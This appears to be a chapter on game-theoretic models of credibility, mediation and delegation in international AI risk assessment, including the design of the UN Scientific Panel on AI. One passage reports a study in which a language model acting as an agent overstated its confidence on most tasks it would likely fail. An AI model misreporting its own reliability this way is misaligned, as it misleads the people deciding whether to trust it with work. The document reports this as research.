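In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make a case for openness about capability too, because the rivals in their model can keep responding to each other. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm outruns safety, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, they can only race. When it is high, they keep pace with safety in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct.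 In between, either can happen, and if the firms keep to the slower pace, it is because each knows that sprinting would set off a race.

That threat works only if rivals notice the sprint in time. When firms keep new models internal before deploying them, a cheating firm can build a lead first. At intermediate risk, firms can sustain the slower pace only if this delay is short enough, while at high risk they can sustain it however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to firms. If so, regular reports on internal systems would be most valuable to countries that are already trying to hold back, since each would learn quickly if another had stopped holding back.

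### How rivals' reactions create a bias

A country can have a reason to shade its report even if it wants exactly what the panel wants. Suppose a country would like safeguards set at its true level θ, so that its bias is zero. A rival reads the same finding, and each rise of 0.1 in the assessed level a makes the rival cut corners in a way that costs the country 0.024. Its total loss is then

$$(a-\theta)^2+0.24\,a$$

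which is smallest at a = θ − 0.12. The country now behaves like the developer with a bias of 0.12, whose unchecked word could convey only two categories. It has acquired this bias before it writes anything, just by expecting the rival to read the result.

If a high finding would instead persuade the rival to give up, the sign changes and the country wants to exaggerate by 0.12. In a decisive race, the same country may want to look harmless when it is slightly ahead and formidable when it is far ahead. A weak country that fears attack may want neither a low nor a high finding, and may refuse to be assessed. A country's preference also changes as the race becomes more decisive, so its past candour is a poor guide to its next report. A panel often won't know whether to correct a country's report upward or downward.

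The bias depends on how strongly the rival reacts, and a panel has some control over that. If the panel published its findings on danger but not each country's standing, and this halved the harm the rival's reaction does to the country, the country's bias would fall to 0.06. The country could then credibly report three categories instead of two, and the panel's average squared error would fall from 0.035 to 0.019.

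## How a shared assessment loses its credibility

The panel has mostly been the reader until now, but it becomes a reporter when it publishes its findings, and the governments that rely on it have to decide how much to believe. They can check few of the findings themselves, so they judge the panel by its record and by what they suspect its members want.

### What one wrong report costs

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. Advisers become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and useful information, and they sometimes benefit from exploiting the reputation they have built.

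An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a government's trust in a reporter can change. In this example, 70% of AI models are safe. Honest reporters call every safe model "safe", but they also mistakenly call one in ten dangerous models "safe". Dishonest reporters call every model "safe". The government's *trust* is the probability it assigns to the reporter being honest, and it starts at 80%.

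Out of 1,000 reports, honest reporters write 800. They correctly call 560 models safe, wrongly call 24 safe and warn about 216. Dishonest reporters write the other 200 and call every model safe, though 60 are dangerous. The government receives 784 "safe" reports, of which 700 are right, so a "safe" report raises its belief that a model is safe from 70% to 89%.

When a model that the reporter called safe turns out to be dangerous, trust in the reporter's honesty drops from 80% to 29%, because honest reporters account for only 24 of the 84 such cases in the 1,000. The same reporter's next "safe" report raises belief that the model is safe to only 76%.

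| What the government has seen | Trust in the reporter | Belief after the next "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 89% |
| A "safe" report that proved right | 80% | 89% |
| A "safe" report that proved wrong | 29% | 76% |
| Two "safe" reports that proved wrong | 4% | 71% |
| A warning that proved right | 100% | 96% |

A reporter gains no credibility by correctly calling a model safe, because honest and dishonest reporters both do so. Only a warning restores trust. Honest reporters can also lose credibility, since one that assesses 20 models has a 46% chance of wrongly clearing at least one.

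The size of the drop depends on how often honest reporters make mistakes. If they never missed a danger, a single miss would reduce trust to zero. If they missed three in ten, trust would fall only to 55%. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, found that honest mistakes protect dishonest insiders, who can mislead investors repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Tests for dangerous behaviour in AI are still unreliable, so governments shouldn't abandon a panel after one failure, but a dishonest reporter could also keep some credibility after several.

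Unlike the dishonest reporters in the example, Sobel's dishonest advisers tell the truth while it builds their credibility. If half of the dishonest reporters in the example warned truthfully about minor systems, a correct warning about such a system would raise trust to 89% instead of 100%. If all of them did, it wouldn't raise trust at all. A long record of honesty about small matters is therefore weak evidence that a reporter will be honest when they have the most to gain from lying.

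A failure can also mean that the reporter is honest but not very good. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies this with AI agents that tell a user how confident they are before she decides whether to hand over a task. If she assumed that every agent was honest, she would blame each failure on bad luck, and an agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium. When the researchers gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chances of success, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

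The user in this model sees how an agent performs only if she gives it the task. Similarly, if governments halt a system because of a panel's warning, they may never learn whether it was dangerous, so later events are more likely to expose a false reassurance than a false alarm.

### Experts who want to look neutral

Honest experts may also slant what they report. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who shares the decision maker's goals, but whom the decision maker suspects of favouring one conclusion.

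Governments might suspect, for instance, that some experts want AI development stopped whatever the evidence. Suppose, again for illustration, that a system is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and that experts' evidence is right 75% of the time. Governments think that 80% of experts honestly report what their evidence shows and that the rest always warn of danger. A warning then raises governments' estimate of the chance of danger from 50% to 67%, compared with 75% if they were sure the expert was honest.

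An honest expert finds signs of danger in an AI system and warns others, who had thought there was an 80% chance that the expert was honest. If the system proves harmless, that trust falls to 50%. Even if the system proves dangerous, trust falls to 75%, because every alarmist would have warned, while a quarter of honest experts would have misread the evidence and not warned. An expert who says "harmless" earns complete trust, since no alarmist would say that.

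The expert in Morris's model cares only about good decisions, now and later, but might still lie to keep her influence over later ones. With these numbers, lying is worthwhile only if future decisions matter about 34 times as much as the present one. That could be true of an expert who is writing a minor brief and expects to advise on major decisions for years. If experts also worry about funding or reappointment, future decisions would not have to matter as much for them to lie.

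If experts care enough about their reputations, their reports convey nothing, an outcome game theorists call babbling. As honest experts warn less often, a warning becomes stronger evidence that the expert is an alarmist, and falsely reporting "harmless" does less damage because the report carries little weight. Alarmists then have no reason to warn either, since nobody would believe them. The decision maker isn't misled on average, but loses information that the honest experts wanted to share.

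Morris proves that this collapse happens when the current decision matters little compared with future ones. Experts are therefore more likely to shade a routine chapter of an annual report than a finding about an emergency. They are also less likely to shade their reports when they can show afterwards what evidence they had, so governments should worry more about a panel's judgements than about test results that others can reproduce. Concern for reputation also has benefits, because it restrains biased experts and helps to identify them.

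Which conclusions look suspect depends on the bias the audience suspects. If governments suspect experts of industry ties, reassuring findings damage the experts' reputations, so honest experts have a reason to sound alarmed. If governments suspect some experts of favoring reassurance and others of favoring alarm, honest experts can report truthfully when there are only two possible findings. When there are more, Morris expects reports to cluster in the middle. This is a danger for a panel whose critics include both people who fear AI and people who fear regulation.

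*Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) shows that unbiased experts sometimes deliberately take an unpopular position for the sake of their reputation, so an unpopular finding doesn't prove candour.

### Experts who want to look competent

Experts who want to look well informed have a different reason to shade their reports. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses a model in which an evaluator later learns the truth and judges the expert by comparing the report with it. This usually doesn't reward honesty, although it seems to.

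Let's say most researchers think there is an 85% chance that a class of AI systems is safe. An expert whose tests are right 75% of the time gets a result that points to danger, which lowers the expert's estimate to 65%. "Safe" is still more likely to prove right, so the expert reports "safe". Experts with reassuring results report the same thing, so governments learn nothing from the reports and stay at 85%. If the expert had reported the test result, governments would have moved to 65%, and three independent warnings would have moved them to 17%.

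In this simple version, experts with tests this reliable report truthfully only if the starting belief is between 25% and 75%. An expert whose tests are right 90% of the time would put the chance of safety at 39% after a bad result and would warn.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems when most people already held the view in question. If all 40 members of a panel say "safe" when the starting belief is 85%, governments learn nothing, because each member would have said "safe" whatever they found. If the starting belief had been 60%, all 40 would have reported what they found, and their agreement would be nearly conclusive. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that competition doesn't change this as long as the experts' errors are independent, because experts who want to outshine one another face the same incentives as an expert working alone.

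When evidence comes in degrees, experts in the main examples shade their reports towards what everyone expected, because an extreme prediction looks badly informed. Their reports also become coarse. An earlier paper, *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), found that experts could credibly convey the direction of their evidence but not its strength. An expert may be able to say only whether the evidence points to more or less risk than people expected, so a reading slightly above expectations and one far above them produce the same report. If readings follow a normal distribution, the reader should treat both as about 0.8 standard deviations above expectations, the average for the upper half.

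Fear of looking foolish is therefore a third possible cause of vague wording, besides honest uncertainty and a stake in the outcome. The UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident gave no probability for a severe loss of control. The Panel's members may have had no basis for a number, or they may have had one and feared looking foolish.

Experts may lose this caution if they know how good they are. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that when audiences expect an expert's overall conclusion instead of the raw evidence, experts are tempted to exaggerate, because abler experts tend to hold more extreme views.

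Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in a laboratory in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. As the theory predicts, reporters told the truth more often when the facts were more uncertain, and when evaluators assumed that reporters were truthful. The experiment also produced behaviour that the standard theory doesn't predict.

### Wrong, uninformative or disbelieved

A finding can be wrong or uninformative, and governments need different evidence to detect each failure. A "safe" report on a dangerous model is wrong, and governments find out if the danger appears. The "safe" reports of experts who follow the prevailing view are uninformative. Most of them are true, because 85% of the systems are safe, but the experts would have written the same thing whatever their tests had shown. Governments can't detect this from later events, only by learning what the experts saw.

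A finding can also be true and informative but disbelieved. Suppose a panel is honest, detects 90% of dangerous systems and never raises a false alarm. Two governments both start with a 30% chance that a system is dangerous. The first thinks there is an 80% chance that the panel is honest, the second thinks there is a 50% chance, and both think that a dishonest panel would always warn. If the panel warns that the system is dangerous, the first government's estimate rises to 66% and the second's to 45%. The two governments no longer share an assessment of the risk, and if each halts development when its estimate reaches 50%, only the first will halt.

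Events won't bring the governments closer to agreement either. If the danger proves real, the sceptical government's trust in the panel falls slightly, from 50% to 47%, because an alarmist panel would certainly have warned of it.

### Government approval in the IPCC

International scientific bodies handle these risks differently, mainly in how much they involve governments. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a June 2026 analysis by Tony Oweke, explains that governments also help define the questions and review drafts, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. The biodiversity body IPBES works in much the same way. Oweke argues that too much government involvement damages such bodies' scientific credibility, while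 complete isolation can make their findings irrelevant to policy.

The case for approval is that a government can't easily dismiss a sentence it has accepted in public. Other governments also have reason to believe a sentence accepted against a government's own interest, as when an oil exporter accepts one about the harm from fossil fuels.

Readers can lose information about the scientists' findings when governments bargain over an assessment's text. In a hypothetical example, the scientists' evidence supports a risk level of 0.7, and the most reluctant government bargains the text down to 0.5. Readers who know that governments weaken texts by 0.2 can recover the original finding, but those who know only that governments weaken them by between 0 and 0.4 can infer only that the finding lies between 0.5 and 0.9.

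That reader can at least treat the approved text as a minimum. On AI, leading and lagging countries may push for changes in opposite directions. If both have a veto, the approved text may be vague, and readers couldn't tell whether it understated or overstated the evidence.

Approval also takes time. IPCC assessment cycles last six to seven years and IPBES cycles about three, which allows thorough review. Oweke adds that approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A six-year cycle would be of little use for AI, because a finding about the best models can go out of date within months.

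### The UN Panel's design

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is much more independent of governments. The resolution that set it up, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires members to serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The Panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its co-chairs may discuss its work with the Assembly up to twice a year, but the resolution gives governments no vote on the text. The UN Scientific Panel on AI also says that the UN doesn't review or approve its findings.

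Governments disagreed about the Panel's independence. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recounts that the bloc wanted a loose channel for governments to give administrative guidance and a larger part in nominating experts, while the Global North firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Everyone wanted to keep big technology companies from influencing the Panel.

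The design lets the Panel publish quickly. Its first brief appeared about two months after the OpenAI agents' break-ins ended, and no government could veto any of it. But Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, so they are more likely to contain errors. If readers hold briefs to the same standard as annual reports, one wrong brief could cause a drop like the one from 80% to 29%. Readers would react less harshly if they expected more errors from briefs, but they would also believe each brief less. In the earlier example, raising the honest error rate from one in ten to three in ten cuts belief after a "safe" report from 89% to 84%. The Panel labelled its first brief an "advance unedited version", which at least gives readers some reason to expect mistakes.

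Governments keep some influence over the Panel. The General Assembly appoints the Panel's members and may decide whether to continue its mandate during the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, so members who want the Panel to survive have a reason to care how governments see them.

The largest gap is in the procedures. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of governments sets the rules on conflicts of interest, report preparation and approval. Oweke points out that the UN resolution didn't say how the Panel would get such rules, because governments couldn't agree and settled for a vague text. These rules affect how much each member's interests matter. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms. Under majority voting, those four would have a tenth of the votes, but under unanimity any one of them could block a sentence.

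While governments were still negotiating, Morse, Trager and Lall suggested a compromise in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). An Advisory Council could amend the report's language by a two-thirds majority, and would approve the final text by consensus if possible and by two-thirds if not. No single government could block a finding, yet governments would have a stake in it. A large bloc might still have too much power. If the council had the same balance as the General Assembly, the 134 developing countries would hold 69% of the seats, enough to rewrite any sentence without anyone else's agreement.

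The International AI Safety Report relies more on one person, its Chair. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures* gives the report's Chair the final say on who writes it. The Secretariat collects comments from the advisory panel that governments nominate, and the Chair and Secretariat try to settle disputes by consensus. The report's credibility therefore depends heavily on the Chair's. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN Panel, so a government that lost trust in him over one assessment would have reason to doubt the other.

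### What governments and critics have said

The Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote in August 2025, but the consensus didn't last. The Digital Watch Observatory's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members, whom the Secretary-General had recommended from more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Newsday reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

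The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises what governments said about the Panel. The United States called the Panel and the accompanying Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and asked for developing countries to have a fair part in shaping AI governance. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and Iran wanted it to hear developing countries. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other countries, stressed scientific excellence and independence. The United Kingdom urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

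The United States objected to the Panel's authority before the Panel had made any findings. That objection allows Washington to disregard a finding without refuting it. Since so many of the leading AI systems are American, a true finding that the United States ignores could have less effect than a weaker one that it helped to approve.

Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because the expert Russia had nominated managed a leading state-owned bank and had close ties to other Russian institutions. Others have worried about industry money. On 25 September, four days after the Panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

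The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest as candidates and throughout their term, but it does not require public disclosure. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* compares this with practice elsewhere. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of individual declarations, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and an IPCC standing committee reviews confidential declarations. A reader who can't see a declaration has to guess at the member's bias, and may discount honest members too.

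One would expect a panel with ties to AI companies' funders to be lenient, yet the Panel's brief took a grave view of OpenAI's incident. This is evidence of independence only to readers who think alarming findings hurt AI companies. The writer Eryk Salvaggio argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) that warnings of catastrophe advertise how powerful the companies' products are. A reader who believes that both warnings and reassurances serve the industry can't learn anything about the Panel's independence from its conclusions.

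Salvaggio mainly criticizes the definition of AI in the Panel's preliminary report, which he thinks became political in an attempt to be neutral. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases, and the EU's AI Act restored only the wording about design. The Panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and "learn from experience", without mentioning objectives or who sets them. Salvaggio fears this will lead policymakers to ask what AI systems can do and forget who is responsible for what they do.

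He has shown that the wording changed, but his claim about how the change will affect policy is a prediction. The preliminary report also identifies "design and deployment decisions" as the primary drivers of harm, in a sentence he quotes with approval. Still, the Panel can't easily answer his criticism by improving its record, because later events can show whether a forecast was right but not whether a definition was neutral.

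## Intermediaries and delegated decisions

Governments can make better use of what a biased developer knows, without fining or inspecting it, by placing an intermediary between the developer and the reader or by letting the developer choose the response within limits. Either way, the reader gives up some detail or some control, but in the interval model it can still be better off. The numbers below are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

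### A mediator who blurs the message

A mediator hears the developer's report in private and then publishes a recommendation, which the reader is free to ignore. Roger Myerson set out a general theory of such arrangements in 1986. His work includes the revelation principle, which makes it much easier to find a good mediator. The mediator can shade the report in any way the developer would have under a more complicated procedure, so it's enough to consider mediators to whom the developer would willingly tell the truth.

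In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) used this principle to find the best mediator for the model in which every true level from 0 to 1 is equally likely. That mediator deliberately adds noise.

Suppose risk is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the reader wants safeguards that match the risk, and the developer wants them 0.2 lighter. Without a mediator, the developer can credibly report only whether the risk is below or above 0.9, and the reader responds with safeguards of 0.45 or 0.95. A developer whose risk is 0.85 wants safeguards of 0.65, so it reports "low" because 0.45 is closer to 0.65 than 0.95 is.

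Now suppose a mediator asks each developer whether its level is above 0.8. If the answer is yes, the mediator recommends 0.8. If the answer is no, it usually recommends 0.4, but one time in 16, at random, it recommends 0.8. Out of 1,000 developers, 200 answer yes and 800 answer no, and the mediator recommends 0.8 for 50 of those 800, so the reader sees "0.8" 250 times. The 200 dangerous systems average 0.9 and the 50 others average 0.4, so together they average exactly 0.8, and the reader can do no better than follow the recommendation.

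Because of the noise, the reader knows that some systems in the heavy group are fairly safe, so it responds with 0.8 instead of 0.9. The developer at 0.85 now admits its risk, because 0.8 is closer than 0.4 to the 0.65 it wants.

The reader's average squared error falls from 0.061 to 0.053, and the developer's average loss falls by the same amount, but the scheme leaves the 50 unlucky developers worse off. One of them might have a system at 0.1, report it truthfully, and get safeguards of 0.8. That developer would surely appeal, and the scheme would fail if the mediator granted such appeals.

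A mediator that only passed on reports, or left parts of them out, would not help, since the developer could do that itself. Goltsman and colleagues show that no mediator helps once the bias exceeds 0.5, even one that adds noise, and that for biases up to 0.125 the two sides can do as well without a mediator by talking twice. In the two-round version, which Vijay Krishna and John Morgan devised, the developer first says which side of a threshold its system is on. At the same moment, each side names a number, and the two numbers together act as a coin toss that decides whether a developer on the safer side goes on to give more detail. Neither side can control the result alone, and the chance that the talks stop early has the same effect as the mediator's noise.

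### Letting the developer decide

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares asking a better-informed subordinate for advice with handing over the decision. Handing over the decision is better unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the decision maker's uncertainty.

In the interval model, a developer with a bias of 0.2 that sets its own safeguards chooses θ − 0.2. The response is always 0.2 lighter than the reader wants, for a squared error of 0.04. This is lower than the error with a single unchecked message from the developer (0.061) or with the mediator (0.053), because the developer uses everything it knows when it chooses. Full delegation gives a lower error than a single unchecked message whenever the bias is below about 0.29, which includes every case in which such a message conveys any information.

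A minimum makes delegation better still. Suppose governments agree on a floor of 0.2 and let developers choose anything above it. Developers above 0.4 choose θ − 0.2 as before. Those below 0.4 would all like less than the floor, so they take the floor. Their true levels average 0.2, so the floor is right for them on average. The best floor always equals the bias, as long as the bias is no more than 0.5, and the average error is then

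$$\int_0^{2b}(\theta-b)^2\,d\theta+(1-2b)\,b^2=b^2-\frac{4b^3}{3}$$

The error is b(1 − b)/3 with a mediator and b² under full delegation. The table compares both with the error from the most informative cheap talk.

| Bias b | Cheap talk | Mediator with noise | Full delegation | Delegation above a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
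| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

(The model lets a developer choose a response below zero. If zero safeguards were the least possible, full delegation would do somewhat better, with errors of 0.035 at a bias of 0.2 and 0.072 at 0.3.)

Goltsman and colleagues prove that no binding rule, even one that uses chance, beats the floor if the parties can't pay or fine each other. If governments tried to push the response for dangerous systems closer to the level that matches the true risk, developers would understate their risk a little to escape the extra burden. Governments could deter this by making the lighter responses vary at random, but they would lose more from the variation than they gained from the closer match.

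### What a floor would mean for AI

The floor would be an agreed minimum set of safeguards, such as security for an AI model's weights and testing before internal use, and each developer would decide how much to add. Leading developers already set their own risk limits, so current practice is close to full delegation. According to the theoretical model, governments would gain more from adding a minimum than from replacing the developers' choices with a rule based on their unchecked reports.

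With a bias of 0.2, a system at 0.85 would get safeguards of 0.65 if its developer chose them, compared with 0.45 if governments set them after hearing the developer's report. Delegation does worse for the most dangerous tenth of systems. A system at 0.95 would get 0.75 under delegation, but 0.95 if its developer had to report, because the developer of such a dangerous system would report "high". This matters a good deal for AI, since squared error gives equal weight to safeguards that are too light and too heavy. If governments count squared errors on the light side four times as heavily, the best floor doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4.

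To set the floor, governments need some idea of the developers' bias, though a mistake may add little error. If they set it at 0.2 and the bias is 0.3, the error is 0.057, compared with 0.054 under the right floor. A worse problem is a developer that wants the lightest safeguards whatever its system is like. It always chooses the minimum, so its choice reveals nothing about its system, and governments might as well set one level for everybody. Inspectors also have to confirm that developers apply the safeguards they choose.

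Above all, governments have to let developers' choices stand. A developer that picks 0.5 reveals that its system is at 0.7, and the regulator will then want to raise the safeguards to 0.7. If it does, the next developer will choose a lower number, and the choice becomes cheap talk again. Raising the floor each year in response to the previous year's choices would have a milder version of the same effect. Dessein finds that keeping a right of veto typically hurts the party that delegates, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This result is awkward for politicians, who after an accident would have to explain why they had knowingly left a developer's safeguards too light.

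Dessein also shows that handing the decision to an intermediary is sometimes best. Suppose a developer's bias is 0.3, so a panel learns nothing from what it says. A national regulator wants safeguards 0.15 lighter than the panel does. This puts the developer only 0.15 away from the regulator, so it can credibly tell the regulator whether its system is above 0.8. If the regulator decides, it sets safeguards at 0.25 or 0.75, and the panel's error is 0.066. This is still worse than the floor, but better than the 0.083 the panel would get by deciding for itself. If the developer's bias is 0.2, using the regulator no longer has an advantage over full delegation. A regulator that leans somewhat towards its own companies may therefore be more useful to an international panel than a strict one that companies tell nothing.

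### Who would believe a mediator?

The noisy mediator has no preferences of its own, unlike any real mediator. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) models a mediator with preferences, who advises a country on how much to concede to a rival that may or may not be willing to fight.

In his numerical example, the country holds 60% of what is in dispute, the rival has a 50% chance of fighting over that division, and the mediator's evidence about the rival is right 60% of the time. Suppose this evidence suggests that the rival won't fight. If the mediator says so and the country believes it, the country proposes to keep 50%, and the mediator puts the chance of conflict at 20%. If the mediator instead warns that the rival will fight, the country proposes to keep only 42%, and that chance falls to 3%.

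A mediator who cares only about avoiding conflict will give the warning regardless of the evidence, and a country that knows this will ignore the warning. With these numbers, the country can believe the mediator only if the mediator cares about the country's share at least 78% as much as the country does, which rules out an impartial peacemaker.

Kydd illustrates the point with two wars. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, warned Argentina's generals that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain, and the generals didn't believe him. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin warned Belgrade of a NATO ground invasion. Serbia accepted NATO's terms, and Kydd's explanation is that it believed the warning because Russia was on its side. Two cases can't establish much, and NATO was already bombing Serbia at the time.

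A scientific panel has the same difficulty if governments think its main goal is to prevent an AI race. It would then have a motive to tell each government that the danger is great and that the government's rival is ready to slow down. Washington might more readily believe a report of Chinese restraint if it came from an American agency that would rather win the race, and Beijing might need to hear about American restraint from a similar Chinese agency. Two agencies that each favored their own country but separately reached the same finding could persuade more governments than one neutral body.

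Which mediators are credible depends on what they are trying to do. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finds that a mediator trying to build trust between two parties is ineffective if biased towards one side or interested only in cooperation. The credible mediator cares about the issue, holds a moderate position and doesn't find conflict too damaging. These findings apply to mediators who have no commitment to honesty and deal with the parties only once. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, add other sources of credibility. For instance, they argue that democratic mediators face greater consequences for deceiving people, because a free press is more likely to catch them.

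Kydd also doubts that anyone could play the noisy mediator, since a person who wants to prevent conflict won't deliberately cause some at random. The safeguards example has the same weakness. A mediator who cares about getting the response right will always recommend 0.4 after hearing that a system is below 0.8. A recommendation of 0.8 then covers only dangerous systems, so the reader responds with 0.9, and developers just above the split stop admitting their risk.

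A machine could do the job, though. Andreas Blume, Oliver Board and Kohei Kawamura first described the scheme as an unreliable channel that occasionally replaces the sender's message with a random one. Governments and companies could agree on a program that does this, inspect its code and arrange for random draws that nobody can predict or rerun. They would still have to explain to the public why a random draw had put the heavy safeguards on a safe system.

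In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) are more optimistic about human mediators. In their model of two disputants who may go to war, a mediator who can only make recommendations does as well as an arbitrator who can enforce decisions. In the table above, by contrast, the binding floor does much better than the mediator. Whether a panel needs binding powers may therefore depend on whether it mainly settles disputes between rivals or sets safeguards for a developer that knows more than the panel does.

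### Agencies that keep secrets

Governments sometimes stay silent about a rival's violation even though they would like others to know of it. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publishing the evidence would help other countries act, but they withheld it. Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance*. Publishing the evidence would help incriminate the violator, but it would also reveal how the government got it, and the violator could then change its phones, move its equipment or arrest the source.

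If a government removes the sensitive details from its evidence before publication, its claim becomes cheap talk, because other countries have only the word of an interested party. The government could show the full evidence to a few trusted allies, but it usually needs to persuade many more countries than it trusts.

Carnegie and Carson propose an agency that would receive raw evidence in confidence, have its own experts check it against other sources, and publish its conclusion without the details. In terms of the disclosure models, this reduces the drawbacks of disclosing evidence, and readers rely on the agency's reputation in place of the missing details. The agency would therefore need secure storage and a record of rejecting bad evidence as well as confirming good evidence.

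The best evidence in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Carnegie and Carson collected data on the intelligence that governments gave the agency and on every case of nuclear proliferation. As the agency got better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it, and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. They attribute these improvements partly to the end of the Cold War, which could also have reduced the number of suspected facilities in other ways, so the effect on sharing is more convincing than the effect on proliferation.

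An AI vault could hold company records as well as satellite and signals intelligence about undeclared data centres. In a trade dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to give details of its firms' costs, saying that competitors would benefit. The EU could not tell whether this reason was genuine or an excuse. Readers face the same problem when an AI developer claims confidentiality, but an agency that could see the records would know whether the claim was genuine.

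Vetting cannot remove the bias in the agency's vault, because governments choose which evidence to deposit. They have reason to submit evidence against rivals, but not against themselves or their friends. Suppose two rival countries have each hidden ten large training runs. The first country's intelligence services find six of the second's runs, and the second's find two of the first's. The agency confirms and publishes all eight. The findings are all true, but a reader who forgets where they came from will conclude that the second country hid three times as many runs as the first.

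Countries may distrust an international body that uses outside information. Mark Hibbs's *Intel Inside* (2012) describes how the IAEA came to rely on such information after inspectors learned in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from them. The agency called its new approach "information-driven", but Russian diplomats called it "intelligence-driven", and Iran's ambassador accused Western countries of using it to get into the security affairs of developing countries. In 2012, officials from a country critical of Iran leaked a document with nuclear yield calculations to the Associated Press. Hibbs thinks the agency had probably already seen it, and he warns that careless handling of such material would seriously damage the agency's credibility.

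Governments also degrade the evidence they share to protect its source, which makes it harder to authenticate. One official must then judge whether to accept it. The IAEA's head concluded in 2003 that intelligence about renewed nuclear work in Iraq was not genuine, and his successor later accepted intelligence about Iran. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence sharing critical to effective verification, despite the risks to both the intelligence services and the agency.

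An organisation that holds states' secrets can still be useful if some of them leak. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few others, known for cyber espionage, to get into some of his organisation's systems, but the systems still kept out everyone else. This is less reassuring for AI, because the countries best able to break in are also the ones competing to build it. A small office with one function is usually more secure than a large bureaucracy. The UN's AI Panel would be poorly suited to holding secrets, since its members have jobs elsewhere, some of them at technology firms. A separate secretariat could hold the secrets and share its conclusions with the Panel.

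### Separating the assessors from the power to halt

The IAEA detects violations and leaves enforcement to others, as the Heritage Foundation's *Controlling the Bomb* emphasises. An AI regime could likewise have one body assess risk and another decide whether to halt development.

The argument for separating risk assessment from the decision to halt is the one Holden Karnofsky made about Anthropic's old pledge, that honest findings are easier to write when they don't force the writer to pause. But the separation removes this pressure only for the assessors. The developer still cares how the halting body responds and will write its reports with that in mind.

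The split also creates a second cheap-talk problem, between the two bodies. Suppose the experts know a system's true level exactly and want safeguards 0.12 stricter than the deciding governments do. By the interval result, the experts can then credibly convey only whether the level is above or below 0.26. If they report "above", governments set safeguards at 0.63, even if the experts know the system is at 0.95. The governments' average error is 0.035, although the experts make no mistakes.

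If governments bound themselves to follow the experts' recommendation, every response would be 0.12 stricter than they wanted, and the error would fall to 0.014. Capping the experts' choices at 0.88 would lower it to 0.012. Governments could therefore let the experts set safeguards over most of the scale and reserve only decisions on the most drastic measures, which they would be least willing to give up. The experts could also narrow the gap by publishing test records that governments can check rather than take on trust.

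Governments might agree that a finding above some level triggers the halt unless, say, two-thirds of them vote against it within 30 days. Because this veto is hard to use, the arrangement comes close to delegation and gives the experts less reason to slant their findings. But it also puts them back under some of the pressure that the split was meant to remove.

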